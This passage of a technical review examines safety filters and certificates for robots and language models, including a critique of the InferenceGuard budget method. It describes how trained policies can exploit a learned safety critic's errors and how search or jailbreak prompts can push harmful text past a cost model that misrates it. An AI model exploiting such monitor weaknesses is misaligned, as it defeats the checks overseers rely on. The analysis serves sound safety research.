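These times come from an ordinary desktop computer, so verification is practical for systems of this size. The largest network has about 66,000 parameters, but the slowest check involved a much smaller one that needed three million regions. The number of state variables probably limits verification more than network size does. FAITH's humanoid has 29 joints. If each joint has an angle and a speed, halving the range of every variable once gives about $3 \times 10^{17}$ regions. Splitting only where necessary reduces that number, but is unlikely to reduce it enough to make verification practical.

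The certificates also cover only states inside a bounded box, such as cart speeds between −3 and 3. Unless the barrier is negative along the edge of the box, the system could leave the box without violating either condition.

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) alternates between training a network and checking it. A certifier searches for points where the network's error in the reachability equation exceeds a chosen limit, and the network then trains further on those points. Once the certifier proves that none remain, the error limit gives one set guaranteed to contain the true dangerous set and another guaranteed to lie inside it. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) applies verification to a critic that rates actions directly, so the filter needs no dynamics model when it runs. Training such a critic with the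 discounted equation does not by itself guarantee safety, because of the discounting errors described in the second section.

### A proof about the wrong system

Vertovec and colleagues start from known equations of motion. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), the program first learns both the dynamics and the safety function from sampled data. It then trains a value network, searches for counterexamples and tries to prove that none exist. A successful proof is exact for the learned dynamics, but it extends to the real system only if the designer also has a bound on the model's error in every relevant state. For the car, knowing that the brakes always reach at least 4 m/s² would be enough, because the designer could build the barrier for that value.

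The earlier experiments with mismatched dynamics had mixed results. Cheng and colleagues' filter kept a pendulum safe despite a wrong initial model, but it learned the model's error from data. Filters that could not correct a wrong assumption, such as the linear safety layer on the swimmer, did worse.

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) describes a filter that worked on a real soft silicone limb, whose motion is highly nonlinear. The filter has a guarantee under ideal conditions. The paper also reports good performance despite large differences between simulation and reality once the designer has tuned the filter's threshold, but it claims no guarantee in that case. Tuning requires some evidence about the real system, and a threshold that suits one set of conditions may be wrong for another.

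Errors in a filter become more dangerous when a policy is trained with the filter in place. Suppose the filter wrongly allows a risky shortcut in one state out of 1,000. A random policy rarely reaches that state, but if the shortcut earns more reward, a trained policy may go there in every episode. The filter's average error on old data is then a poor guide to how often the new policy will cause harm.

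*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains policies for a competitive robot game with the same filter they use at deployment, so that they learn to work with it. The theory assumes a perfect filter, but the implementation uses a learned critic. The paper calls an action "certified safe" when this critic approves it, a much weaker sense of "certified" than in Vertovec and colleagues' work. A policy trained this way could also learn to exploit the critic's mistakes.

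FAITH reduces this problem by training its filter alongside the task policy and keeping old unsafe and near-boundary experiences in the data. However, a policy can still fully exploit a weak filter. In FAITH's braking test, almost no episodes were safe when the safety weight was set to a quarter of its chosen value. This filter was too weak in general, so the result does not show that the policy exploited isolated errors.

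### A safety budget for a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often train such models to keep the average harmfulness of their responses below a limit. Very safe answers to some prompts can then make up for unsafe answers to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

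*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) instead gives each response its own budget. Its method, InferenceGuard, steers a model's text generation without changing the model's weights.

Ji and colleagues' method adapts Sauté to text. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. A separate network, the cost model, scores harm. The method subtracts these costs from a budget of 10 and gives a large penalty to any response that uses up the budget. Their theorem carries over Sauté's guarantee, which holds for an optimal policy under an infinite penalty.

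Finding the optimal policy over all possible texts is impractical, so the program searches:

1. It samples 128 candidate continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. It scores each one for usefulness and gives the penalty to those that are over budget. In one version, a critic with about 0.7 billion parameters also predicts whether the finished response will stay within budget.
3. If no candidate is safe, it samples once more and avoids tokens that failed candidates used in the same positions.
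4. It keeps the best quarter and continues, up to a total of 128 tokens.

The program that Ji and colleagues tested continues after the second attempt even if every candidate is unsafe, so the theorem does not cover it.

The tests used Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which does. "Safe" in the table means the cost model's total for the response was within the budget. All the search methods shown used 128 candidates, and times are in seconds per response.

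| Method | Alpaca: safe | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: time | Beaver: safe | Beaver: reward | Beaver: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.47% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.89% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beam search, weighted cost | 50.19% | 6.58 | 32 | 87.35% | 8.63 | 64 |
| Beam search, budget | 58.89% | 8.29 | 39 | 97.36% | 10.31 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.14% | 7.08 | 65 | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

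The improvement over the original models is large, although responses take 30 to 65 times as long to generate. About 9% of Alpaca's responses still exceeded the budget according to the same cost model that guided the search. Beaver's 100% is consistent with the theorem but does not prove that responses stay within budget with probability one. If the test used all 3,400 test prompts in the dataset, the true rate of responses over budget could still be up to 0.09%.

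The comparison with weighted costs is less convincing because Ji and colleagues fixed the weight, usually at 5. They call these baselines Lagrangian, but a Lagrangian method normally adjusts the weight until the constraint holds. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also criticises existing methods for relying on hand-tuned penalties, and proposes a Lagrangian framework for the same setting.

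Ji and colleagues state that the remaining budget can only fall. This requires nonnegative costs, but all their average costs for Beaver are negative. If the budget is computed from the same scores, harmless text can offset a harmful sentence in the same response. However, the average costs and the budget may be on different scales, because the original Alpaca's average cost is only 1.33 although 71% of its responses exceed the budget of 10.

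### Safe according to whom?

Ji and colleagues state in their abstract that the guarantee holds with respect to the given cost model. They use the same model to train the critic, guide the search and score the results, so if the cost model rates a harmful response as harmless, the search may choose that response and the evaluation will count it as safe.

Searching can make such errors more common among the final responses. Suppose the cost model catches 99% of harmful candidates and accepts all harmless ones. If 90% of the candidates for some prompt are harmful, about 8% of those it accepts are harmful too. If 99.9% are harmful, the share rises to about 91%. In both cases, the safety rate among accepted candidates is 100% as measured by the cost model. Independent human ratings of the final responses could reveal the difference.

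A user who looks for prompts that mislead the cost model would make the problem worse. Ji and colleagues have not yet analysed whether the guarantees hold under such attacks, known as jailbreaks, and leave this to future work.

Formal verification does not easily solve this problem. In the barrier tests, the unsafe set can be a disc of known radius, but nobody has an equivalent formula for harmful text. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies classifiers that screen text for language models, notes that "harmful behavior" has no natural specification over possible texts. It therefore verifies the classifiers in the space of their internal activations and reports that this exposed vulnerabilities. Such a proof can show that a classifier flags every point in a chosen region, but someone still has to establish that the region contains the texts people would consider harmful.
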